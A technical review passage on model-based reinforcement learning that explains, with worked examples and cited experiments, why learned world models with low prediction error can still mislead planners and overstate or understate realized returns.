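Suppose a robot has to get into the next room. There are 1,000 state-action pairs, and the validation set weights them equally. The model predicts 999 of them exactly. The one exception is pushing against the wall, which the model wrongly predicts the robot will pass through. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.001.

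The robot can also try the door, which sticks, so this route works only 60% of the time.

| Route | Predicted success | Realized success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Wall | 100% | 0% | +100 points |

The optimizer picks the wall, because 100% is more than 60%. The robot then never gets through.

In terms of the identity, if the task is treated as a single decision, the chosen policy always pushes at the wall, so this state-action pair has an occupancy of 1 under the policy but a weight of only 1/1,000 in the validation set. Multiplying the validation error of 0.001 by the ratio of 1,000 gives 1, which is the gap of 100 percentage points. More generally, if no state-action pair is more than c times as frequent under a policy as in the validation data, the policy's average absolute error is at most c times the validation error.

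Another model with the same average error could be harmless. If all 1,000 predicted success probabilities were off by 0.001, the average error would again be 0.001, but the optimizer would choose the door because no single prediction would be far off.

A validation set is a sample, so it may not contain the wall. A set of 1,000 random draws from the 1,000 pairs misses the wall about 37% of the time, and the measured error is then exactly zero. Recorded data may contain even fewer pushes at walls, because people who demonstrate a task rarely make them. If only one recorded action in 100,000 is a push at the wall, the expected validation error falls to 0.00001, but the gap is still 100 points.

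### Which states to train on

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this ratio affects the quality of the chosen policy. They first analysed a simple procedure that they call Batch. It collects transitions from some exploration distribution, fits the model with the lowest error on them, and optimizes a policy in that model. The chosen policy's cost exceeds that of any rival policy by at most

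optimization error + ½ × (c_chosen + c_rival) × H × model error

The model error is an average over the exploration distribution. H is a scaling factor that grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). For each policy, c is the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy and the exploration distribution. Ross and Bagnell constructed cases in which the policy is exactly as bad as the bound allows.

A large c_rival is unavoidable, since a model can't learn about a good policy from data that never show what that policy does. The bigger problem is c_chosen, because nobody knows which policy the optimizer will choose until the model exists. Ross and Bagnell expected the worst case to be common in practice, because the model may greatly underestimate the cost where data are sparse, which leads the optimizer to choose policies that go there. Uniform exploration limits the ratio, but only to the number of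 state-action pairs, which is 1,000 in the wall example.

Their solution adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method from imitation learning. In each round, half of the new transitions come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real system. The procedure then fits a new model to all the data so far and optimizes a new policy. Collecting data this way removes c_chosen from the bound. In the wall example, the first policy pushes at the wall, so half of the new data are failed pushes. The old model's average error on the new data is about 0.5, up from 0.001.

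If the optimizer works well and the exploration data cover what a good policy does, then after enough rounds either the procedure finds a good policy or no model of the chosen type fits the combined data. In the second case, the designer needs a better type of model. The guarantee applies to the best policy from all rounds, or to a random mixture of them, but not necessarily to the last one.

Ross and Bagnell tested both procedures on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle a point. DAgger outperformed Batch with all three sources of exploration data they tried, while Batch did well with only one source in each hovering task. An older method, which used expert data in the first round and only its own policies' data afterwards, improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further exploration data. They report how well the policies performed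 in the simulator, but not how well the learned models predicted they would perform. The experiments therefore support mixing exploration data with data from the learned policies, but they don't measure how much this reduces optimistic bias.

### Equal one-step error, different plans

One-step error can be misleading even when it is measured in the right states. Talvitie (2017) demonstrated this in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship left and right and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, earns 10 for a hit, and earns another 10 for hitting the column that contains the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move back and forth.

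The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way the bullseye is moving, so the model can't reliably predict its next position, though it can predict everything else perfectly.

This limitation matters in a rollout, even though the player can earn points without hitting bullseyes, because the model receives its own flawed image as the next input. The game never produces such an image, so the model has no training data for it and makes more errors, which distort the following image further. After a few steps the targets themselves disappear, which makes the model almost useless for planning even though its one-step error is the lowest possible for a model of its type.

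Another model of the same type makes exactly the same errors on real images but gives sensible predictions when given one of its own flawed images. Its targets stay in place, and an agent can plan with it.

The two models have identical one-step errors in real states, the only states that the identity averages over. They differ in V̂, the predicted return from the next state onwards, because computing V̂ requires rolling the model forward through imagined states. In this game the errors lead to pessimism, because shooting at the targets looks less rewarding than it is when the model predicts that they will soon vanish.

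To fix this, Talvitie runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the game's next image from the model's own flawed image. This produced a good policy with moving bullseyes, where ordinary one-step training failed. When the bullseyes were fixed, which the model can represent perfectly, ordinary training on states from the planner's rollouts did better.

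The remedy also has a problem with random environments. If the environment flips a coin and a perfect model flips its own, the results differ half the time, and the training procedure counts each difference as an error. Talvitie's guarantees therefore assume a deterministic environment.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound on how errors accumulate. Suppose the model's error is at most ε per step, and any difference between two input states grows by a factor of at most L in the model's predictions. After K steps, the error is at most

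ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and K = 50, the limit is 0.5 if L = 1, but about 11.6 if L = 1.1. One-step error measures ε but not L, so two models with the same one-step error can have very different limits.

*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) gave each model 300 candidate sequences of five actions and measured how much worse the model's top-rated sequence performed in the simulator than the best candidate. Even over this short horizon, the gap differed substantially among models with similar one-step errors.

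### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training optimizes the model for accurate predictions, but the agent's goal is a high reward, and improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

They measured the relationship on 1,000 models of cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. All the models came from PETS, an agent that plans with learned neural networks. For each model, they compared the reward its planner earned with the model's log-likelihood on validation data, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the next states that occurred.

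On validation data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to yield higher returns. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and was no longer clear on data that represented the whole space. This fits the identity, because states from expert runs are closer to those that a successful policy visits.

Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that was accurate but bad for planning. They started with a cartpole model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that such models exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training often finds them.

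Validating on whole trajectories instead of randomly shuffled transitions slightly strengthened the relationship between likelihood and reward for both cartpole and half-cheetah. For half-cheetah, using larger random batches didn't account for all of the improvement. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a single outlier can dominate the error of a random batch.

They also tried giving more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory, which is similar to weighting each error by how often a good policy visits that transition. With small datasets, this helped the agent learn cartpole from less data. But the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which leaves the agent little to learn. None of these experiments compared predicted with realized returns, so they show that accuracy and reward can diverge, but not how often this leads to optimistic predictions.

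### Scoring rewards over several steps

Since one-step error misses so much, an obvious alternative is to score the model over many steps, and only on rewards. Researchers start the model from a recorded state, run it through the recorded actions, and compare the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. Visual details such as curtains then matter only if they affect the reward. This measure is often called the MuZero loss, after a system that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games.

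*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives two cases in which this loss fails. In the first, the agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room C, and going right gives the reverse. A policy that goes left in room A and right in room C always gets a reward of 1.

A wrong model could always put the agent in a room B, where both directions give a reward of 0.5. Its squared error would always be 0.25. The true model picks room A or C at random, independently of the recorded outcome, so it predicts the wrong reward half of the time and has an average squared error of 0.5. Training therefore selects the wrong model, even with unlimited data, and that model predicts only half of the good policy's true return.

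Jiang's other case is deterministic, and its wrong model is far too optimistic. The agent presses L or R a fixed number of times, H. The true reward depends only on the last press and is 1 for L and 0 for R. The wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for pressing R every time. An optimizer using this model would choose that sequence, which has a predicted return of 100 and a realized return of 0.

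If the training data come from random presses, this error can show up in the loss only when a recorded episode consists entirely of R. An episode of H presses does so with probability (1/2)ᴴ. For H = 20 this is about one in a million, so a dataset of 10,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing such an episode.

The data cover this example reasonably well. No policy visits any real state-action pair more than twice as often as the data do, compared with 1,000 times as often for the wall. Checking the model's one-step state predictions would reveal the error at once, because the model mispredicts the next state about half of the time. The wrong model's state records every button pressed so far, whereas the real system's next state is the same whichever button the agent presses.

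Jiang considers it reasonable to object that the data cover only a tiny part of the states the wrong model predicts, but replies that one-step maximum-likelihood training succeeds with the same data. The example also applies to models that keep their own internal state and learn only from rewards. The internal states of such models can't be compared directly with the real next state.

### One-step error and planning in JEPA world models

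In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) examined joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a newer kind of world model that predicts an internal representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Each model learns its own representation, so the raw prediction errors of two models aren't comparable.

To get a common scale, Cheung and He trained a decoder that reads physical quantities, such as a block's position, from the model's representations of real observations. They then froze the decoder and applied it to the predicted representations. Comparing the two results shows how much of the error comes from the prediction and how much was already in the representation.

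Researchers took released versions of LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters, and trained them for five more epochs, with three training runs per task. In the most detailed test, on a block-pushing task called PushT, they measured one-step error and planning success after every epoch. Each evaluation used the same 50 test tasks.

They also sorted the test tasks by how often the training data had the block near its starting position:

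| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Success, sparse data | Success, medium | Success, dense | Success, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80.0% | 90.1% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 87.5% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 94.7% |

The first epoch improved both accuracy and planning. After that, the error kept falling in every training run, but overall success barely changed. Across the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between one-step error and success was −0.010.

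This near-zero correlation is compatible with either no further benefit from accuracy or a small, steady one. If success had kept rising with accuracy at the rate of the first epoch, the last four epochs would have added only about 1 percentage point. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't detect differences smaller than 4 to 7 points.

Before the extra training, the model's success rate was 20 points lower where data were sparse than where they were dense, and its one-step predictions were also worse there. The sparse region still had room for improvement after the first epoch, so a ceiling on success can't explain why planning stopped improving. Cheung and He also raised the share of training examples from sparse regions from 27% to 44%, but this didn't detectably improve planning success or predictions of the block's position in those regions.

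A navigation task called TwoRoom gives stronger evidence of a mismatch. The extra training cut one-step error by 93%, but the success rate changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The interval is approximate because it comes from three training runs. Before the extra training, the released model succeeded in 82–88% of trials, so it had room to improve.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) also tested LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and found that whether lower prediction error goes with better planning depends on the distance to the goal. It compared three checkpoints by their one-step error, measured relative to a prediction that nothing moves. At a goal offset of 25, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as the error fell from 0.829 to 0.410 to 0.116. At an offset of 100, the two most accurate checkpoints did worse than random actions, and the one with the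 lowest error was the worst planner of the three.

### When average error is still useful

Validation error is still an easy way to detect a poor model. In these experiments, it tracked planning success for nearby goals in TwoRoom, for the first extra epoch in PushT, and for Lambert and colleagues' models with expert data.

It is most informative about the policy that collected the data. That policy's occupancy matches the validation distribution, so the ratio c is 1. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that its return gap satisfies

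|Δ| ≤ √2 × R_max × γ/(1 − γ)² × √ε

R_max is the largest reward per step, and ε is the model's average error on the data-collecting policy's states and actions, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the gap is at most about 1.3 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same error, the bound is 140, which is more than the maximum return of 100, so over long horizons the bound can be useless even for the data-collecting policy.

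For other policies, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with an additional term that grows as the policy diverges from the one that collected the data. Staying close to the data keeps this term small, but an optimizer without that restriction can select policies that make it large.

How the error is measured also matters. Many neural world models predict a single next state and learn by minimizing its distance from the real one. Jiang shows that a small distance implies a small error in value if V̂ changes smoothly between nearby states. This smoothness condition holds in standard linear control problems, where the value is a quadratic function of the state, but fails at the edge of the shelf, where one centimetre determines whether the cup falls.

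## Imagined and real returns compared side by side, 2013–2020

Before learned world models were common, roboticists ran optimized policies both in hand-written simulators and in the real world.

### A walking robot in simulation and reality

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) used a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined its gait, and its score was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, searched for good gaits in the simulator. Over ten searches, the winning gait covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot, a gap of +883 mm. The real distances varied a lot between searches, but even the upper end of their 95% interval, about 670 mm, is only about half the simulated average.

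The gaits had only two parameters, so the researchers could test the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation, then interpolated within each set to map the distance covered. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had only one important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits that went far in simulation barely moved the real robot. The researchers attribute this to slipping feet, which the simulator modelled poorly, and to unstable gaits, in which small inaccuracies have large effects. Many other gaits covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality.

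The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm in both. The simulator was therefore roughly right about how far the robot could walk, but wrong about which gaits would get it there. Splitting the gap into bias and shortfall, as in the section on the optimizer's curse, gives

gap = (1,294 − 1,500) + (1,500 − 411) = −206 + 1,089 = 883 mm

The first term is the bias and the second is the shortfall, which here is larger than the gap. Correcting the forecast to 411 mm would have made it accurate, but the robot would still have walked over a metre less than it could have.

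Mouret and colleagues therefore tried to predict where the simulator could be trusted. They fitted a "transferability function" that estimates how closely the real robot will follow a simulated gait. Its inputs are the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. They then searched for gaits that scored well on both simulated distance and predicted agreement. Every 20 generations, they took the candidate that differed most from the others, ran it on the real robot and updated the function.

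With about ten real trials, this produced gaits that went about as far in reality as in simulation. On the real robot, they also went farther than gaits from any alternative, including one that optimized directly on the robot with 20 trials. The researchers argue that a simulator's failures can be easier to predict than the real distance, because a simple rule, such as distrusting fast leg movements, may identify many bad gaits, whereas predicting the distance requires learning the physics. They acknowledge that their problem was easy, with two parameters and many good gaits, so ten trials may be far too few for a more complex robot.

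### A Doom player trained inside its own model

*World Models* used a learned simulator. In its task, taken from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model formed by these two networks.

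In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. In others, its movements made a forming fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The researchers believe these tricks were easier to find because the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, which they liken to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

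The model predicts probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how randomly it samples from them. At a low temperature it nearly always produces the likeliest outcome. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 episodes of the real game. The ± values describe the variation in scores:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Gap |
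|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | not reported | 210 ± 108 | – |

The largest gap in the table, at τ = 0.10, probably comes from the model overrating all policies rather than from the controller exploiting it. The monsters in the model never fire, whatever the player does, because firing is a separate, less likely outcome that the sampling never reaches. Almost any policy would therefore score close to 2,100 in the model. Random play would have a gap of about +1,890, nearly the same as the trained controller's, so the excess gap would be close to zero. Training in this model therefore doesn't favor policies that can dodge.

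Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and makes it harder for the controller to find tricks that work only in the model. At τ = 1.15, the gap is negative because the model is harder than the game. Its fireballs move less predictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. If the scores in the model also average 100 episodes, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±150 at τ = 1.15 and ±60 at τ = 1.30, so the gap at τ = 1.30 is indistinguishable from zero.

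The controller trained at τ = 1.30 survived only 753 steps in the game, compared with 1,092 at τ = 1.15. The extra randomness made the model too difficult to learn from, although it also led to a less risky strategy with more consistent scores. A small gap between predicted and actual scores means the forecast is accurate, but the policy can still be mediocre. A negative gap doesn't rule out exploitation, because randomness can lower the predicted score by more than exploiting the model's errors raises it. Finding the best temperature also required tests in the real game.

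### MBPO and its negative gap

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, found that predicted returns tended to be too low even though nobody had tuned the model to be harder than reality. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the results.
2. Train several neural networks on the stored data to predict the next state and reward.
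3. Pick stored states at random and run the policy from each for k steps in the model, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
4. Train the policy and its value estimate on these short rollouts.

Every imagined rollout starts in a state that the environment really produced, and it ends before the policy can drift far into states that exist only in the model. Janner and colleagues derive a bound that shows the trade-off in choosing k. It simplifies to

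J(π) ≥ J_branch − 2R_max × (γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ))

J_branch is the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps. R_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term because the new policy acts for more of the time, but they increase the second.

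Adding another step improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best number of steps is 11. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the best number is zero, which means not using the model at all. The best number is also always zero in another version of the bound, which uses the model's error under the old policy and a worst-case assumption about how that error grows as the policy changes. The case for using the model therefore depends on how accurate it is in the states the new policy visits.

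On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts retained much of the method's benefit. Gradually increasing the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps worked best. 200-step rollouts were accurate enough for learning but gave worse results, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate.

To check for model exploitation, the researchers plotted a trained Hopper policy's accumulated reward in the model and in the real environment. The two were highly correlated, and the researchers concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if its training rollouts are short enough. They also reported that model returns tended to be lower than real returns across all their tasks, but gave no figures for this.

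This is weaker evidence against exploitation than it may seem, because the two curves can be highly correlated even if the model's returns are consistently too high or too low. A robot that keeps hopping accumulates reward in both the model and the real environment. The researchers also say that their models of other environments weren't necessarily as accurate, so Hopper was a favourable case.

The comparison also uses predicted returns over whole episodes, which MBPO never trains its policy to maximize. MBPO trains the policy on short rollouts and a learned value estimate, so any overestimate that the policy has learned to exploit may be in that estimate. Detecting it would require comparing the estimated values with real returns, as Lin and colleagues later did for TD-MPC2.

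The negative gaps may come from errors that build up over long rollouts. When the researchers replayed one 450-step sequence of hopping actions 1,000 times in the model, the motion gradually became irregular. Hopping requires precise coordination, so a random disturbance is more likely to make the robot fall than hop faster. If these errors are the cause, long rollouts make a skilled policy look worse than it is, much as a high temperature did in Doom.

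Short rollouts don't remove an error that occurs at every step, because a value estimate trained on them still adds up that error over all future steps. A model can also make a mistake like the one about the wall in the previous section in a single step. MBPO can correct such mistakes, as DAgger does, because it keeps collecting real data with its current policy.

### "Delusional world models"

*Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the choice of network matters. It changes MBPO to use the most favourable of its networks' predictions at each step instead of a random one. This deliberate optimism was meant to encourage exploration.

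They tested nine settings on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task. They varied the number of networks and excluded networks whose predicted return was too far from the average, using a strict limit, a loose one or none. The table shows how many real steps the agent needed to solve the task, averaged over ten training runs:

| Limit | 3 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |
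| Loose | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| None | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |

An appendix headed "Delusional World Models" plots rewards in the model and in the real environment over 3,000 steps. It includes the pendulum policies mentioned in the first section, which earned high rewards in the model and almost none in reality. One example is ten networks with no limit. The plot's two colours have opposite meanings in the text and the caption, but the text is explicit that the high reward was in the model.

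The researchers found that without a limit, the agent tended to use the networks with the lowest validation accuracy, which is the optimizer's curse at the level of single predictions.

The ten-network agents without a limit took 5,850 steps on average to solve the task, but the plot stops at 3,000. Most of these agents were therefore probably still learning during the period when the plot shows a large gap. The gap didn't stop them from eventually succeeding, but it probably contributed to the delay.

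The experiment is weak evidence of how optimistic ordinary MBPO is, because ordinary MBPO chooses a network at random, which avoids this selection. MBPO's code also uses only the most accurate of its networks for rollouts, which further limits the influence of bad ones.

### MBPO on a second set of tasks

MBPO's reputation came mainly from its results on OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar simulated robots and uses the same physics engine. On six of them, MBPO never did better than a random policy. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm MBPO uses to train its policy, learned these six tasks from real data alone. Aligned Latent Models, another method that trains on imagined data, also failed on the six tasks but learned them without the imagined data.

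These MBPO experiments used one-step rollouts, so short rollouts alone did not prevent failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. The error fell well below 25% on six Gym tasks. It stayed above 100% on the Control Suite's hopper tasks, which is worse than always predicting zero, and above 25% on the other failed tasks.

The researchers measured these errors on stored data, so the figures don't show whether the errors favoured the policy. They tried to address possible causes of the failures, including overestimated values, inaccurate models and the tendency of neural networks to lose their ability to learn, but a substantial difference between the two sets of tasks remained. The failures therefore show that imagined data can ruin learning, but not that optimistic bias was the main reason.

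The problem had gone largely unnoticed for five years. Only two earlier studies had reported MBPO results on the Control Suite, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that running their six-task comparison with the original code would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor.

### What determines the size and sign of the gap

Agents that plan while they act can limit the gap by replanning. *Dream-MPC* predicts only three steps ahead before it replans from a real state, so errors in the predicted states have little time to accumulate. It also compares only five action sequences, whereas the planner it replaces samples 512 in each of six rounds. Comparing fewer sequences reduces the optimizer's curse, although Dream-MPC also adjusts each sequence to raise its predicted return.

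This design fits the small differences between predicted and real returns mentioned in the first section, but a comparison on one task can't show how much replanning contributed.

A short horizon also makes the agent more dependent on its value estimate. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the first three steps account for only about 3% of the discounted return, so with a three-step horizon the other 97% comes from the learned value. Replanning doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that it can pass through a wall, the robot will keep pushing against the wall each time it replans.

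The prediction horizon, restarts from real states and replanning mainly affect how large the gap between predicted and realized returns can become. Whether predictions are too high or too low depends on which errors dominate. Selecting policies by predicted return pushes predictions up relative to realized returns. Added randomness pushed them down in Doom, and accumulated errors may have done the same in Hopper.

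The Hopper and pendulum plots show only trained policies, and the Doom table gives no score for random play inside the model, so none of them shows the gap between imagined and real returns for an untrained policy. The quadruped study ran thousands of gaits that no optimizer had chosen, both in simulation and on the real robot, so the researchers could tell that the simulator was wrong about particular gaits rather than too optimistic about walking in general.

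## Models trained to raise the policy's return, 2020–2022

The models described so far learn to predict accurately, and their optimism comes from prediction errors or from choosing policies by predicted return. Joint model-policy optimization instead trains the model and the policy on a shared objective that includes the policy's return, so the model also learns to raise that return. The aim is to remove the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. In a random environment, the shared objective also makes the model optimistic, and more data won't remove the optimism.

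*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method of this kind, VMBPO. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced MnM, which changed the objective so that it can never exceed the logarithm of the real return.

### A lower bound on the real return

Let R(τ) be the return of a rollout τ, and assume that it is always positive. Let p(τ) be the probability of τ when the policy acts in the real environment, and q(τ) its probability when the same policy acts in the model. Then

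log J(π) = log E_p[R] = log E_q[R × p/q] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)]

The middle step replaces real rollouts with imagined ones and multiplies each return by p/q to compensate. The last step uses Jensen's inequality again, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Eysenbach and colleagues reach this result by treating the return as the probability that a rollout solves the task, so log J(π) is the log-probability of success.

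The probabilities of the start state and of the policy's actions are the same in p and q, so they cancel in log(p/q). This leaves a sum over steps of the log ratio between the true probability of each next state and the model's probability of it.

To get a reward for each step, Eysenbach and colleagues treat discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at any step. A second use of Jensen's inequality then gives the corrected reward:

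r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p(s′|s, a)/q(s′|s, a)) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The last term is a constant. The average discounted sum of r̃ over imagined rollouts is at most log J(π) for any model and policy. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma also covers every policy, but their method works only with a small, finite set of states.

The true probability p is unknown, so MnM trains a classifier to distinguish real next states from ones the model generated. If the classifier is perfect and is trained on equal numbers of both, its odds C/(1 − C) equal p/q, where C is the probability it assigns to a next state being real. If C is 0.8, the odds are 4, which adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the reward. If C is 0.1, the odds are 1/9, which subtracts about 2.20.

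The policy trains inside the model on the corrected reward r̃. The model trains on the same objective by generating next states with a high V(s′) + log(C/(1 − C)), where V(s′) is the future corrected reward. The first term favours next states that lead to high reward, and the second favours realistic ones.

### Why the best model is optimistic

Without limits on what the model can represent, the best model is

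q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ)/E_p[R]

The best model makes each rollout more or less likely in proportion to its return. Suppose a policy's return is either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only the environment's randomness decides which. The true average is 2.0. The best model gives the return of 1 a probability of 25% and the return of 3 a probability of 75%, so it predicts an average of 2.5.

The model's average return is E_p[R²]/E_p[R], which equals the true average plus the variance divided by the true average. Here the variance is 1 and the true average is 2, so the gap is 0.5. If the environment is deterministic, the variance and the gap are both zero.

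This optimism can be extreme in tasks that either succeed or fail. The cup-placing robot succeeds 60% of the time. If failure earns 0.01 instead of 0, so that every return is positive, the best model predicts success 99.3% of the time.

The corrected reward removes the bias. For the two returns above, the corrected scores are

log 1 + log(0.50/0.25) = log 2
log 3 + log(0.50/0.75) = log 2

Every rollout gets the same score, which is the logarithm of the true average. So the same model gives either a biased forecast or a valid bound, depending on which reward one sums.

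*Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also trains a classifier to estimate p/q, but multiplies the rewards by this ratio instead of adding its logarithm. In the example, both outcomes then give exactly 2 (1 × 0.50/0.25 and 3 × 0.50/0.75). According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), this kind of estimate has the lowest variance when the model is q*. An optimistic model can therefore be the best one for estimating returns, if one applies the correction.

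Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula for q* only for a more complex version of their objective, which also learns its own discounting. The best model in that version may need to depend on the whole history of a rollout, and they have no algorithm for training it. In the simpler version that MnM uses, the best model multiplies the true probability of each next state by roughly exp(V(s′)). This also favours states with high value, but the bound may stay below the true value.

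In both versions, the best model overstates the probability of favorable outcomes that are possible. It gives impossible events, such as a robot passing through a wall, a probability of zero, however high their return would be.

### VMBPO and risky policies

VMBPO uses the same kind of correction, but adds up the rewards themselves instead of their logarithms. Chow and colleagues make the probability that an action is optimal proportional to exp(ηr), where η is a positive number that sets how strongly rewards count. For a given policy, the highest value that the objective can reach is log E_p[exp(ηR)]. Dividing by η puts it on the scale of returns:

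(1/η) log E_p[exp(ηR)] ≈ J(π) + (η/2) × variance of the return

By Jensen's inequality, the left side is never less than J(π). VMBPO therefore aims at an upper bound on the real return, and the bound is higher for policies whose returns vary more. With returns of 1 and 3 and η = 1, the two methods' best models compare as follows:

| | Real environment | MnM | VMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a return of 3 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
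| Average return | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.76 |
| Corrected score, on the scale of returns | – | 2.0 | 2.43 |

VMBPO's correction removes only part of the overestimate. If another policy always earned 2.2, it would be the better choice, and MnM's score would rank it above the gamble, but VMBPO would still score the gamble higher, at 2.43. A smaller η reduces the overestimate. With η = 0.1, the gamble's score falls to 2.05.

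Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a task with three states. Moving right leads to a slightly higher reward than moving left, but wind knocks the agent out of the right-hand state half the time, so left is better on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO learned to go right and got lower returns that varied much more.

VMBPO also favors lucky outcomes when it trains its model. It weights each recorded transition by exp(ηr + V(s′) − Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value the agent expected before it saw the outcome. A transition that turned out one unit better than expected counts about 2.7 times as much as one that matched expectations, and one that turned out a unit worse counts about 0.37 times as much.

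Chow and colleagues compared VMBPO with other methods on six simulated control tasks. VMBPO averaged 2,695 on Hopper and MBPO averaged 2,203, but both had standard deviations above 900. On Walker2D, the two methods averaged 3,592 and 3,575. PETS did better than either on HalfCheetah. As Wei and colleagues point out, Chow and colleagues didn't test the properties the theory predicts, such as how optimistic the models became. HalfCheetah's physics is also deterministic, so a task like this gives an agent little opportunity to rely on favorable random outcomes.

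### Tests in small grids

Eysenbach and colleagues tested MnM's theory on a 10 × 10 grid in which a random move replaced the agent's chosen move half the time. The agent earned 10 at the goal and 0.001 elsewhere. MnM learned the task faster than VMBPO and Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a model. In a noisier version of the grid, MnM's model changed the random moves so that they tended to carry the agent toward the goal.

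The comparison with Q-learning somewhat favors MnM because, in this experiment, the researchers calculated MnM's model from the true dynamics and the current value estimates, whereas Q-learning had only its recorded transitions. The result shows that an ideal optimistic model can help, but not that an agent can learn one quickly enough to gain from it.

The MnM paper plots exactly computed objectives against the true return in a version of the grid with different rewards. MnM's objective always stayed below the logarithm of the true return. Removing both the correction and the logarithm, or only the logarithm as in VMBPO, made the objective too high. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to measuring a return gap, and it confirms that the optimistic model overestimates returns under the ordinary reward.

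Another experiment used a model that couldn't represent the environment because it had to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3 × 3 block. Near an obstacle, it therefore predicted some chance of moving through. The agent avoided these places and reached the goal with the correction, but without it tried to go through the wall and never got there. The classifier didn't have the model's restriction and could locate the obstacles exactly. A learned classifier might make the same errors as the model, and the correction would then miss them.

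### The deep version on robot tasks

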